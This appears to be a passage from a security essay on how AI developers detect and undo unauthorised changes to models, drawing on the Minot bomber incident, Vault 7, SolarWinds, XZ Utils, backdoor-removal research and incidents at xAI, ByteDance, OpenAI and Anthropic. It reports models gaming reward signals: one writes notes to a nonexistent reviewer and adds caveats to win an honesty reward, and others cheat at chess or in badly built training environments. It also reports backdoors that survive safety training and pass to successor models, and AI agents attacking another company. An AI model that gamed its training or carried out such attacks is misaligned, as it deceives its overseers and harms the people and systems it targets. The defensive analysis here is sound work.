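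The checklists told crews to "verify which payload is installed", and some crews didn't think this meant they had to look. Crews also used to record serial numbers and sign for the weapons at every handover. The Air Force kept this practice for the warheads of land-based missiles but chose to drop it for bomber weapons on the grounds that these normally moved only within a base, which probably sounded sensible.

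Inspections might have caught all this, but they had narrowed too, and some required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that General Larry Welch, who led the Board's review, told a Senate committee that their scope had become "more and more limited" until they no longer demonstrated readiness.

The Board also blamed decisions made far above Minot. Generals and senior civilians worked full time on nuclear weapons in 1990, but by 2007 most of the people doing so were colonels or mid-level officials. B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and the main training course for new crews included no nuclear flights. The Board thought there were good reasons for most of the underlying changes, such as the end of the Cold War and the demands of other conflicts, but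 nobody seems to have considered their combined effect.

A task force under the former defence secretary James Schlesinger carried out a second review. Its *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management* (2008) describes a "dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission, the result of about 15 years of decisions. National leaders had never relaxed the official standard of zero defects. The task force also examined an earlier mistake, in which the military twice sent Taiwan sensitive parts of nuclear missiles in 2006 instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The military didn't properly recover the parts until March 2008.

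The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticises Schlesinger's task force for mixing its repairs with advocacy for nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to treat the task force's views on strategy with caution, but it casts little doubt on the skipped checks, which the Board described independently.

Minot was an accident, and the missiles were physical objects that somebody at Barksdale was bound to unload. An AI developer that skipped the equivalent checks would face people who wanted to exploit the gap, and nobody might discover the changes they made.

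### The CIA's software network

The CIA offers a closer parallel to an AI company because its failure involved a network for developing software. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reported on the leak that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released a heavily redacted copy of the report in 2020.

The task force called everyday security practices at the CIA's hacking centre "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and users could access old data indefinitely. The centre had prioritised building new tools over protecting its own systems. It did not properly monitor user activity on its network, so the CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened. The task force could only estimate that the thief had taken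 between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It added that if a foreign state had stolen the files and not published them, the CIA might still have been unaware of the theft.

Federal prosecutors later described what the insider, a software developer named Joshua Schulte, had done. After a dispute with a colleague, his managers moved him to another team. In April 2016, he used his administrator rights to restore his own access to a project he had left. Managers noticed, warned him and took administrator rights away from the developers. But he had secretly kept an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April, he used it to restore his rights and copy the backups. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted log files to hide what he had done. A jury convicted him in 2022.

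Schulte stole the tools and isn't known to have altered them. But someone able to restore his own access rights, reset a system and delete the logs could probably have changed the code too. If he had, nothing WikiLeaks published would have revealed it.

The case is weaker evidence of decline than Minot. Some of the missing controls, such as user monitoring, may never have existed on that network, and the redactions make it hard to tell. But the case does show that a secretive agency with strict vetting can supervise its developers poorly when it values their output. The managers responded to the first warning sign but overlooked one open session.

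### Organisations that kept their discipline

Some organisations have done dangerous work for decades with very few serious accidents, although theories of decline can make failure sound inevitable. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini examined why these organisations had so few accidents. Their research group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations.

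These organisations trained constantly and looked hard for small errors. On a busy flight deck, authority passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. Crews rewarded people who reported mistakes. In one often-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson admitted that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day. Sailors also watched one another's work, which seems to have made them more careful in this setting.

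Carriers achieve this even though many of their crew are very young and leave within a few years, which should encourage a developer worried about staff turnover. But the researchers chose these organisations partly for their good records, so they couldn't show how often others follow the same practices and fail. Flight-deck crews also have a strong reason to stay alert, since a mistake can kill them within seconds, whereas an engineer who skips a hash comparison may never learn whether it mattered.

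Controls on the use of nuclear weapons have an even longer record. Nobody is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authorisation since 1945. The United States requires at least two people to be present when staff handle these weapons, and Bunn reports that Russia's guards use a three-person rule. Since the 1960s, the United States has also fitted many weapons with locks, called permissive action links, that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

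Eighty years without an unauthorised nuclear detonation would rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The controls may also have eroded. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the US Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

The Defense Science Board found little loss of focus in other units of the same defence department, including the crews of land-based missiles and the Navy's operational and technical units. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports that Schlesinger's panel, in its final report, also credited the Navy with maintaining credible stewardship. The Navy had kept one technical organisation, with almost the same structure as in the Cold War, under a rear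 admiral whose main job was nuclear weapons systems, while the bomber units had acquired many other jobs. This suggests that erosion depends heavily on whether anyone senior still has the task as their main job.

A later review by the Board found that the Air Force's reforms had corrected many of the deficiencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Progress Report on Nuclear Enterprise*, and the same magazine's *Bottom Line* reports further improvement after that. But the Board's first follow-up, three and a half years after Minot, had already recommended fewer inspections, as Hans Kristensen notes in *Defense Science Board*. That may have been sensible if the inspections had become a burden. In 2014, however, the Air Force disclosed that dozens of launch officers at a Montana base, part of the missile force the Board had praised in 2008, had cheated on proficiency tests or known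 about the cheating.

### What an AI developer could copy

Stable technology is the condition an AI developer most obviously lacks. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970, so crews have had decades to refine one set of procedures. AI companies replace their models every few months and much of their hardware and software within a few years. A check that made sense for one system may not fit the next, so engineers may have a good reason to drop it. A model that was kept unchanged would be much more like the missile in this respect.

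Slow change also gives people time to notice when someone removes a safeguard. The Navy can delay a missile test without losing customers to a rival, whereas an AI company that delays a release may start losing them within weeks. A state agency that built AGI would face less commercial pressure, but the Minot and Vault 7 incidents both happened at state agencies, whose leaders had other priorities.

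Frequent rehearsal is easier for an AI developer to copy. Bunn describes mock attacks on US nuclear plants using equipment similar to laser tag gear, though the tests are less realistic because the guards know when they will happen. An AI developer could have a small team make harmless unauthorised changes to a test copy of a model, without warning, and measure how long the rest of the staff took to notice. If the team made 20 such changes in a year and staff caught them all, the developer could be 95% confident that staff catch at least 86% of changes of that kind. An attacker might try a different kind, but rehearsals would still give staff a regular reason to do checks that otherwise never find anything.

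A developer can also have software enforce a check. If a server can load only models with a valid signature, a tired engineer cannot skip the check. Coded locks on nuclear weapons have a similar advantage over a rule requiring crews to check visually. But people still decide which programs are exempt and who may use the emergency override, so the control may still erode through exceptions. Norman warns that the most dedicated workers are the ones who will defeat a control that gets in the way of their work. Somebody therefore has to review the exceptions regularly and remove those that are no longer justified, but staff can stop doing that review too.

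### How much erosion adds

Suppose the chance of an undetected unauthorised change starts at 0.1% a year. If it stays there, the constant-risk formula gives a total of about 3% over 30 years. If it instead doubles every five years, it passes through 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, and reaches 3.2% for the last five years. The chance of getting through all 30 years is then

0.999⁵ × 0.998⁵ × 0.996⁵ × 0.992⁵ × 0.984⁵ × 0.968⁵ ≈ 0.73,

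which leaves a total risk of about 27%. These rates are illustrative. The table also shows what would happen if the developer periodically overhauled its controls and brought the risk back to 0.1%.

| Yearly risk | Total over 15 years | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Doubles every five years | 3.4% | 27% |
| Doubles every five years, with an overhaul after 15 years | 3.4% | 6.8% |
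| Doubles every five years, with an overhaul every ten years | 2.0% | 4.4% |

If a developer loses one independent layer that stops 70% of attempts, its risk rises by a factor of 3.3. Losing one such layer about every nine years would be enough to double the risk every five years, on average.

The developer would also struggle to learn from experience that its controls were eroding. Its chance of getting through the first 15 years without an undetected change is 98.5% with constant risk and 96.6% with doubling risk. Even if it knew that no such change had occurred, it would have almost no evidence about whether its risk was constant or doubling. It would have to measure the controls themselves, for example by counting skipped comparisons, unexplained log gaps and open exceptions.

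Regular overhauls remove most of the added risk in this calculation, provided they fully restore the controls and somebody orders them before anything goes wrong. The second condition may be harder to meet. Expert panels warned the US Defense Department in 1995, 1998 and 2006 that its attention to nuclear weapons was declining. The Defense Science Board found that these and similar reports had produced little effective or lasting response before the flight from Minot.

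## Whether a discovered alteration can be reversed

A developer whose controls have lapsed can still recover if it finds an unauthorised change and can undo it. Restoring an edited system prompt takes minutes, and xAI has restored Grok's. But if a developer finds a flaw in a model whose output was used to train later models, it may have to discard all of them. The table lists alterations from easiest to hardest to undo.

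| Alteration | Repair | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Restore the old text | Every approved version of the prompt |
| Changed serving software | Reinstall an approved version and restart the servers | The source code and signed copies of earlier programs |
| Swapped weights | Reload the approved file | A signed copy that the intruder couldn't reach |
| Poisoned training data | Remove the poison and retrain, or try to train the behaviour out | Dated datasets, a log of the order in which the model read them, and checkpoints from throughout the run |
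| Compromised model whose output trained its successors | Retrain every affected successor | All of the above for each generation, with labels showing which model wrote which text |

A developer can roll back a prompt, a program or a swapped weights file because an approved original exists. If the training data was poisoned, no sound version of the finished model exists. To roll back any alteration, the developer must also know when it happened.

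### How long alterations go unnoticed

SolarWinds learned from a customer that hackers had corrupted its build system. Its report *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first malicious versions of its Orion software to 20 February 2020. The company heard about them on 12 December, nearly ten months later. The intruders had inserted test code in October 2019, and TechTarget reports that they had already been inside the company's systems for nine months by then. As of May 2021, SolarWinds still hadn't determined when or how they first got in. A developer in that position can't be sure which of its backups predate the intrusion.

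The customer was FireEye, a security company. Kevin Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that an alert had shown an employee's account registering a second phone for login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him calling the warning a "severity-zero alert". FireEye's staff investigated anyway and learned that the employee had no new phone. Over 100 people worked on the investigation, and they exhausted almost every other lead before taking the SolarWinds software apart and finding the hidden code.

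A routine control exposed the attack, but the customer that ran it had unusual skills. SolarWinds itself had investigated problems reported by two customers, one of them with the help of two outside security companies, and had missed the malicious code both times. It later thought both reports might be connected to the attack.

The intruders had removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020. Comparing the build system with an approved version after that might have shown nothing wrong, even though nearly 18,000 customers had received an altered update (US Government Accountability Office, *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)*, 2021). FireEye and two other companies later used a kill switch in the malicious code to disable it, but Mandia said this didn't remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. Similarly,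 replacing a compromised model would not repair the software it had written or reverse the decisions it had influenced.

In December 2015, the network equipment company Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its firewalls. Part of it had been there since 2012 and could let an eavesdropper decrypt customers' private traffic. Juniper's first repair restored a value that the intruder had replaced in the program's random-number generator. But cryptographers had long suspected that this generator contained a backdoor even before the intrusion, so the restored version was also doubtful. Weeks later, Juniper said it would remove the generator altogether.

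The backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, had a much shorter dwell time. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then hid the backdoor in the version released on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than normal. He traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after the release. The discovery was largely luck, since a better-written backdoor might not have caused a delay. The Debian version of Linux went back to an earlier release of XZ, but Jia Tan had worked on that release too, so people also had to check it.

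These three cases are too few to give a typical dwell time, and they are probably biased towards short ones because nobody can count alterations that remain undiscovered.

An accident at Anthropic shows how slowly a developer may notice a change in a model's behaviour. In September 2025, the company reported that three faults in its serving systems had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. The earliest began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how the company distributed its traffic. Users complained for weeks, but Anthropic said that its own evaluations hadn't captured the problem, and that the overlapping faults produced confusingly different symptoms on different hardware.

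None of these faults changed the weights, so a hash comparison would not have detected them. Engineers could correct a fault fairly quickly once they had identified it, and most of the delay was in finding it. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would presumably cause fewer complaints.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

If the training data was poisoned, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the poisoned data, remove that data and resume training. For example, if a 100-day training run saves a checkpoint every ten days and first uses poisoned data on day 72, the developer can resume from the day 70 checkpoint and repeat the last 30 days of training.

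Restoring an earlier checkpoint works well when somebody has poisoned the data for a particular late stage of training, but badly when they have planted web pages. Developers usually shuffle web text, which scatters the poisoned pages through the whole run. If there are 250 of them in random positions, the first will appear on average only 0.4% of the way through. The chance that a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through is free of poison is 0.9²⁵⁰, or about four in a trillion.

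A few poisoned documents may not be enough to create a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues described earlier, 250 documents did so but 100 did not. A checkpoint from the first third of the run might therefore be usable, since the model would have been trained on only about 83 of the 250 by then. However, a larger model or a different backdoor might have a lower threshold, and even these few documents might make the model easier to poison later.

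The developer also has to know which documents to remove. Investigators who know the trigger can search for it in the data, but a search won't help if the poisoned documents never mention the trigger, as in the inductive backdoors described earlier.

### Training a backdoor out

Retraining a frontier model takes months and a lot of money, so a developer that finds a backdoor would much rather remove it from the existing model. The obvious approach is to train the model further on good behaviour. Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt.

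*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all the standard safety training Hubinger and colleagues tried. This included training on examples of good answers, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but kept its backdoor.

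Researchers have since found better methods, particularly for a developer that knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edit the weights directly. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and average its internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in which the trigger shifts that activity. They then change the weights in the middle and later layers so that those layers can no longer shift the activity in that direction.

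A crude version of this edit makes the model less safe, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the rate of harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points when those directions were left unprotected, and by about six points when Kim and colleagues protected them. The table shows how often a backdoor still worked after each treatment, averaged over six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion weights.

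| Treatment | Needs the trigger? | Gemma model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Further training on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| Further training with the trigger added to each clean example | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| NEEDLE, the direct edit | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE's results are impressive, but they come from small models whose backdoors the researchers had planted during a brief later stage of training. Backdoors learned from the start of training, like those Lasnier and colleagues studied, might be harder to remove. NEEDLE also did worse on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, one of which still worked 15.5% of the time after the edit.

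A developer that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try to remove it by planting a second one. The developer chooses a trigger, trains the model to respond to it, then trains that response away, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways, so removing one may disrupt the other.

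Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this approach on an agent with eight billion weights that could use tools such as email and online banking. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, or its trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. They then trained away the new backdoor in 40 runs, and in 35 of these the original ended up working less than 5% of the time. An attacker can make the defence harder by planting several backdoors. When the model contained two to four, planting another erased each of them only about 36% of the time.

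These researchers could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoor themselves. A developer that didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether its model was one of the 35 or one of the other five. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the internal activity of a model that had stopped responding to it. Nobody knows whether later training could revive a backdoor from such traces.

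### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Cryptographers have shown that a developer can sometimes be certain of removing a backdoor it cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

One approach starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To find 37 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 18, and asks for 37 + 18, which is 55, and 45 − 18, which is 27. She then asks for 55 + 27 and gets 82. Each question looks random, so a fault that affects only 37 + 45 is unlikely to spoil the answer. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If she repeats the procedure 101 times with new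 random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models that make predictions. They don't need to inspect the weights or assume anything about how an attacker altered the model. But they do have to assume that the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function.

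The approach requires splitting a request into random, unrelated requests whose answers combine to answer the original. Nobody knows how to do this for most of what a language model does, such as writing a secure login page. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models. For now, a developer could use it only for narrow prediction tasks.

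### What a successor inherits

Removing a backdoor from one model does not undo any harm to later models that have already trained on its output. Some of that output may itself be harmful. For example, if the compromised model wrote code with security flaws, a successor trained on that code could learn to write the same flaws by imitation.

Subliminal learning, mentioned earlier, is a less obvious route. In experiments published in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal, though generally only if it shared the teacher's base model. A mathematical argument supports the result. If two models start with the same weights and one is then altered, training the other to imitate its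 output tends to move the other's weights in the same direction, whatever the output is about.

Backdoors can pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

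Inheritance was incomplete in these experiments, and it may depend on how the model is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inheritance results from LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In the paper's tests, the inheritance disappeared when all the weights were trained. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it in a small model even when every weight was trained.

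Tang and colleagues also dispute that the two models must share a base. They found some transfer between models that had different starting weights, training data or designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students did so, and the typical gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.

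Other experiments have also mostly found that traits transfer weakly through numbers between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student from the same base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from the Llama family did so in a few percent. The same paper notes that ordinary prose carries traits between families more readily than numbers do.

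Having an unrelated model write the training text, as suggested earlier, therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The risk is greatest when a developer builds several releases on the same base model and trains each one on text written by the previous release.

### Nine months and two successors

Suppose someone tampers with a model, A, just before its release. Four months after that release, the developer releases B, trained partly on A's output, and after eight months it releases C, trained partly on B's. It discovers the tampering after nine months. Both successors are now suspect, and the last safe checkpoint is one of A from before the tampering.

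The developer will want to keep C, which is its best product and may be sound. If each successor had an 80% chance of inheriting a flaw from a compromised predecessor, C would have a 64% chance of being compromised after two steps. If the chance at each step were only 25%, C would still have about a 6% chance of being compromised, roughly 60 times the 0.105% limit set earlier for a single release. Reducing that 6% to the limit would require an audit that caught more than 98% of compromised models. The best set of tools in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of its audits.

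Rebuilding is safer but slow. A developer that goes back to the safe checkpoint has to repeat nine months of work, so at its original pace it will stay nine months behind schedule. It could probably go faster the second time, since it already knows what to build. If it finished a clean A immediately and then needed two months each for B and C, it would have a clean C in month 13. The next model would come out in month 17 instead of month 12.

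To do this, the developer needs the data it collected during those nine months, with the text from A and B removed. Without labels showing which model wrote what, it might have to discard everything it collected since A's release. Labels wouldn't cover text that customers produced with A and published on the web. The developer would also have to check any code that A or B wrote for its training and evaluation systems. Banerjee and Aarne describe the same problem for customers in their scenario of a compromised coding agent, where companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell sound code from poisoned code.

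Finding the tampering within three months would have avoided most of this, because B would not yet have been released and the developer could have stopped its training. If the tampering went undetected for as long as it did at Juniper, at least nine successors would be suspect. Keeping old checkpoints that long is cheap, since storing ten two-terabyte checkpoints for each of three models a year would take 60 terabytes a year. But a checkpoint from before the tampering would be more than three years old, and few customers would accept it while the developer rebuilt everything since.

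## Whether AI companies have kept their controls in force

A developer can rebuild a compromised model only if its staff have kept checkpoints, logs and labels in good order, often for years before anyone needs them. AI companies rarely publish figures on how consistently they do such work. Most public evidence comes from a few incidents, journalists' interviews with employees, and what the companies choose to disclose.

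In about half of the best-known incidents, people gained unauthorised access but aren't known to have changed anything. These incidents are evidence of weak access control, and so only indirect evidence about tampering.

| Incident | What the person reached | Did anyone alter a model's code? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training jobs for a research project | Yes, according to the company | The company |
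| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Yes | Users |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Yes | Users |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Shared code repository | No, though the intruders proposed one harmless edit | The intruders reported it |
| Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | A conference room | No sign of it so far | Employees |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT systems | No, according to Anthropic | Anthropic says it spotted part of it before the intruders' report |

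### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users asked xAI's chatbot Grok who spread the most misinformation. They found from the reasoning it displayed that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who controls xAI, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

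On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's earnings, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that somebody had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. It admitted that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI has not publicly named the person, so outsiders can't tell how senior they were.

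xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that anyone could inspect them. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. The second promise is the most revealing. If one employee could get around the review, xAI had a rule about approvals but not true multi-party authorisation.

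xAI did publish the prompts, and they soon proved useful. When Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, outsiders could see that the company had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it then deleted the line. xAI put most of the blame on an update that had been live for 16 hours and had brought outdated code back into use. It is unclear whether the company has kept the published prompts complete and up to date since then. Even a current copy would not prove that xAI's servers were using the same text, which would take something like the signed proof of model and prompt that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

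Users easily noticed both prompt changes because the changes made Grok say strange things in public. An instruction that slightly biased Grok's answers on a subject few users asked about would have been much harder to notice.

### Changes made during training

ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected.

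According to ByteDance, an intern who was unhappy with how his team shared out resources wrote and altered code to disrupt its training jobs during June and July. The company sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The outcome of the lawsuit is unclear, and ByteDance said he had denied responsibility, so the case rests on the company's account. If that account is right, an intern kept up fairly crude sabotage for weeks, even though his team presumably wanted to know why its training was failing.

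Unauthorised changes can happen without an attack, as they did at Anthropic. The company avoids training a model on its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, because this might teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that some training runs accidentally trained models on their chains of thought. Engineers traced the problem to several misconfigurations and found other faults in code that had grown messy over time.

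The same post describes a control falling behind the work it was supposed to check. Much of a model's later training takes place in "environments", sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A badly designed environment can reward the model for cheating. Anthropic built software to flag bad environments and had people decide what to do about each one. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once someone had fixed them.

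Even then, Anthropic acknowledged, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This closely resembles the earlier hypothetical example of staff who stop investigating gaps in a log, except that it happened within months of a complete overhaul. Anthropic wasn't looking for tampering, but a saboteur who slipped a bad environment into training would have benefited from the same mistake.

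The company has also caught and reversed an unwanted change. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. It went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the training environments and resumed, which set training back three days. Engineers would not have had this kind of warning from a dormant backdoor, because it doesn't affect a model's behaviour until it is triggered.

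### OpenAI's shared repository

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude models (Mint, *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*). They found a flaw in the software that ran OpenAI's public forum and used it to collect the tokens that kept users signed in. Some tokens belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. The researchers reached the company's internal code through one employee's account.

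That code sat in a "monorepo", a single repository shared by many projects. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) argues that companies need to distinguish between what an account can read, change and merge into the approved version. The Hacktron researchers could read files and propose changes. They proposed adding their company's name to a documentation file to prove they had got in, and then stopped. OpenAI didn't accept the change. In its own review, OpenAI found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories.

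The intruders got past the controls on reading, but the separate control on merging was still in force, and they never properly tested it. An edit that advertises a hacking team is easy to reject. A serious attacker would have written something that looked like routine maintenance and submitted it under the employee's name. The incident doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught such an edit, which is the question that matters for unauthorised changes.

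Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the Hacktron team spent less than $3,000 on AI and took less than 72 hours. RAND's third security level is meant to stop attackers with far more money and people, but it concerns model weights, and OpenAI says the monorepo holds none. A control can also become inadequate while fully in force because attackers get better tools. The attack on the forum failed at first with an older Claude model and succeeded the day after the researchers began, once Anthropic had released a newer one.

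OpenAI thanked the researchers, cancelled the affected tokens and narrowed what forum tokens could do. But some OpenAI staff had worried about the shared repository for years. In a Reuters investigation published in November 2026, five people familiar with the company's security said that anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have put off intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

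Three people told Reuters that employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently checked those changes for security flaws. The changes were presumably authorised, but a malicious one might have gone through without much scrutiny.

OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain critical details of its models. If that is right, Hacktron's route would not have given direct access to the weights. OpenAI did not say when the regular reviews began, so it is harder to tell whether an old control had lapsed or had never existed.

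### The recorder and the sales software

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder, disguised with toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, he had worked there since July 2025, and security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended. Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

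The allegations remain unproven. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government was involved, and that the authorities have not shown that any recordings reached a foreign state. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

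If the charge is true, neither hiring checks nor more than a year of employment revealed that an engineer was willing to spy on his employer. The company found the device within about two days, but it was behind a television, where somebody was bound to look eventually. That kind of chance discovery wouldn't expose a line of code altered by the same person.

In October, a security start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through ordinary business software. Its staff tried for a few days without success, then turned to AI agents, which succeeded in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said they had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations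 with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Infobae reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, but it sells cybersecurity, so it benefits from an alarming story. Alex Stamos, an outside security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. He added that connecting outside software is a huge problem for any company.

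As far as is known, neither incident gave anyone a way to alter a model, but both could help someone who wanted to. A foreign intelligence service could use salary records and private messages to learn which engineers have access to the weights and which of them are short of money or angry with their managers. Thieves would be interested in the same people. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China, though that case also involved theft rather than changes to a model.

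### Warnings that managers set aside

The employees Reuters spoke to said that colleagues had taken their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider had got into the company's Slack and taken details about GPT-4.

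*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), in the New York Times, reports that two employees emailed executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. They said nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

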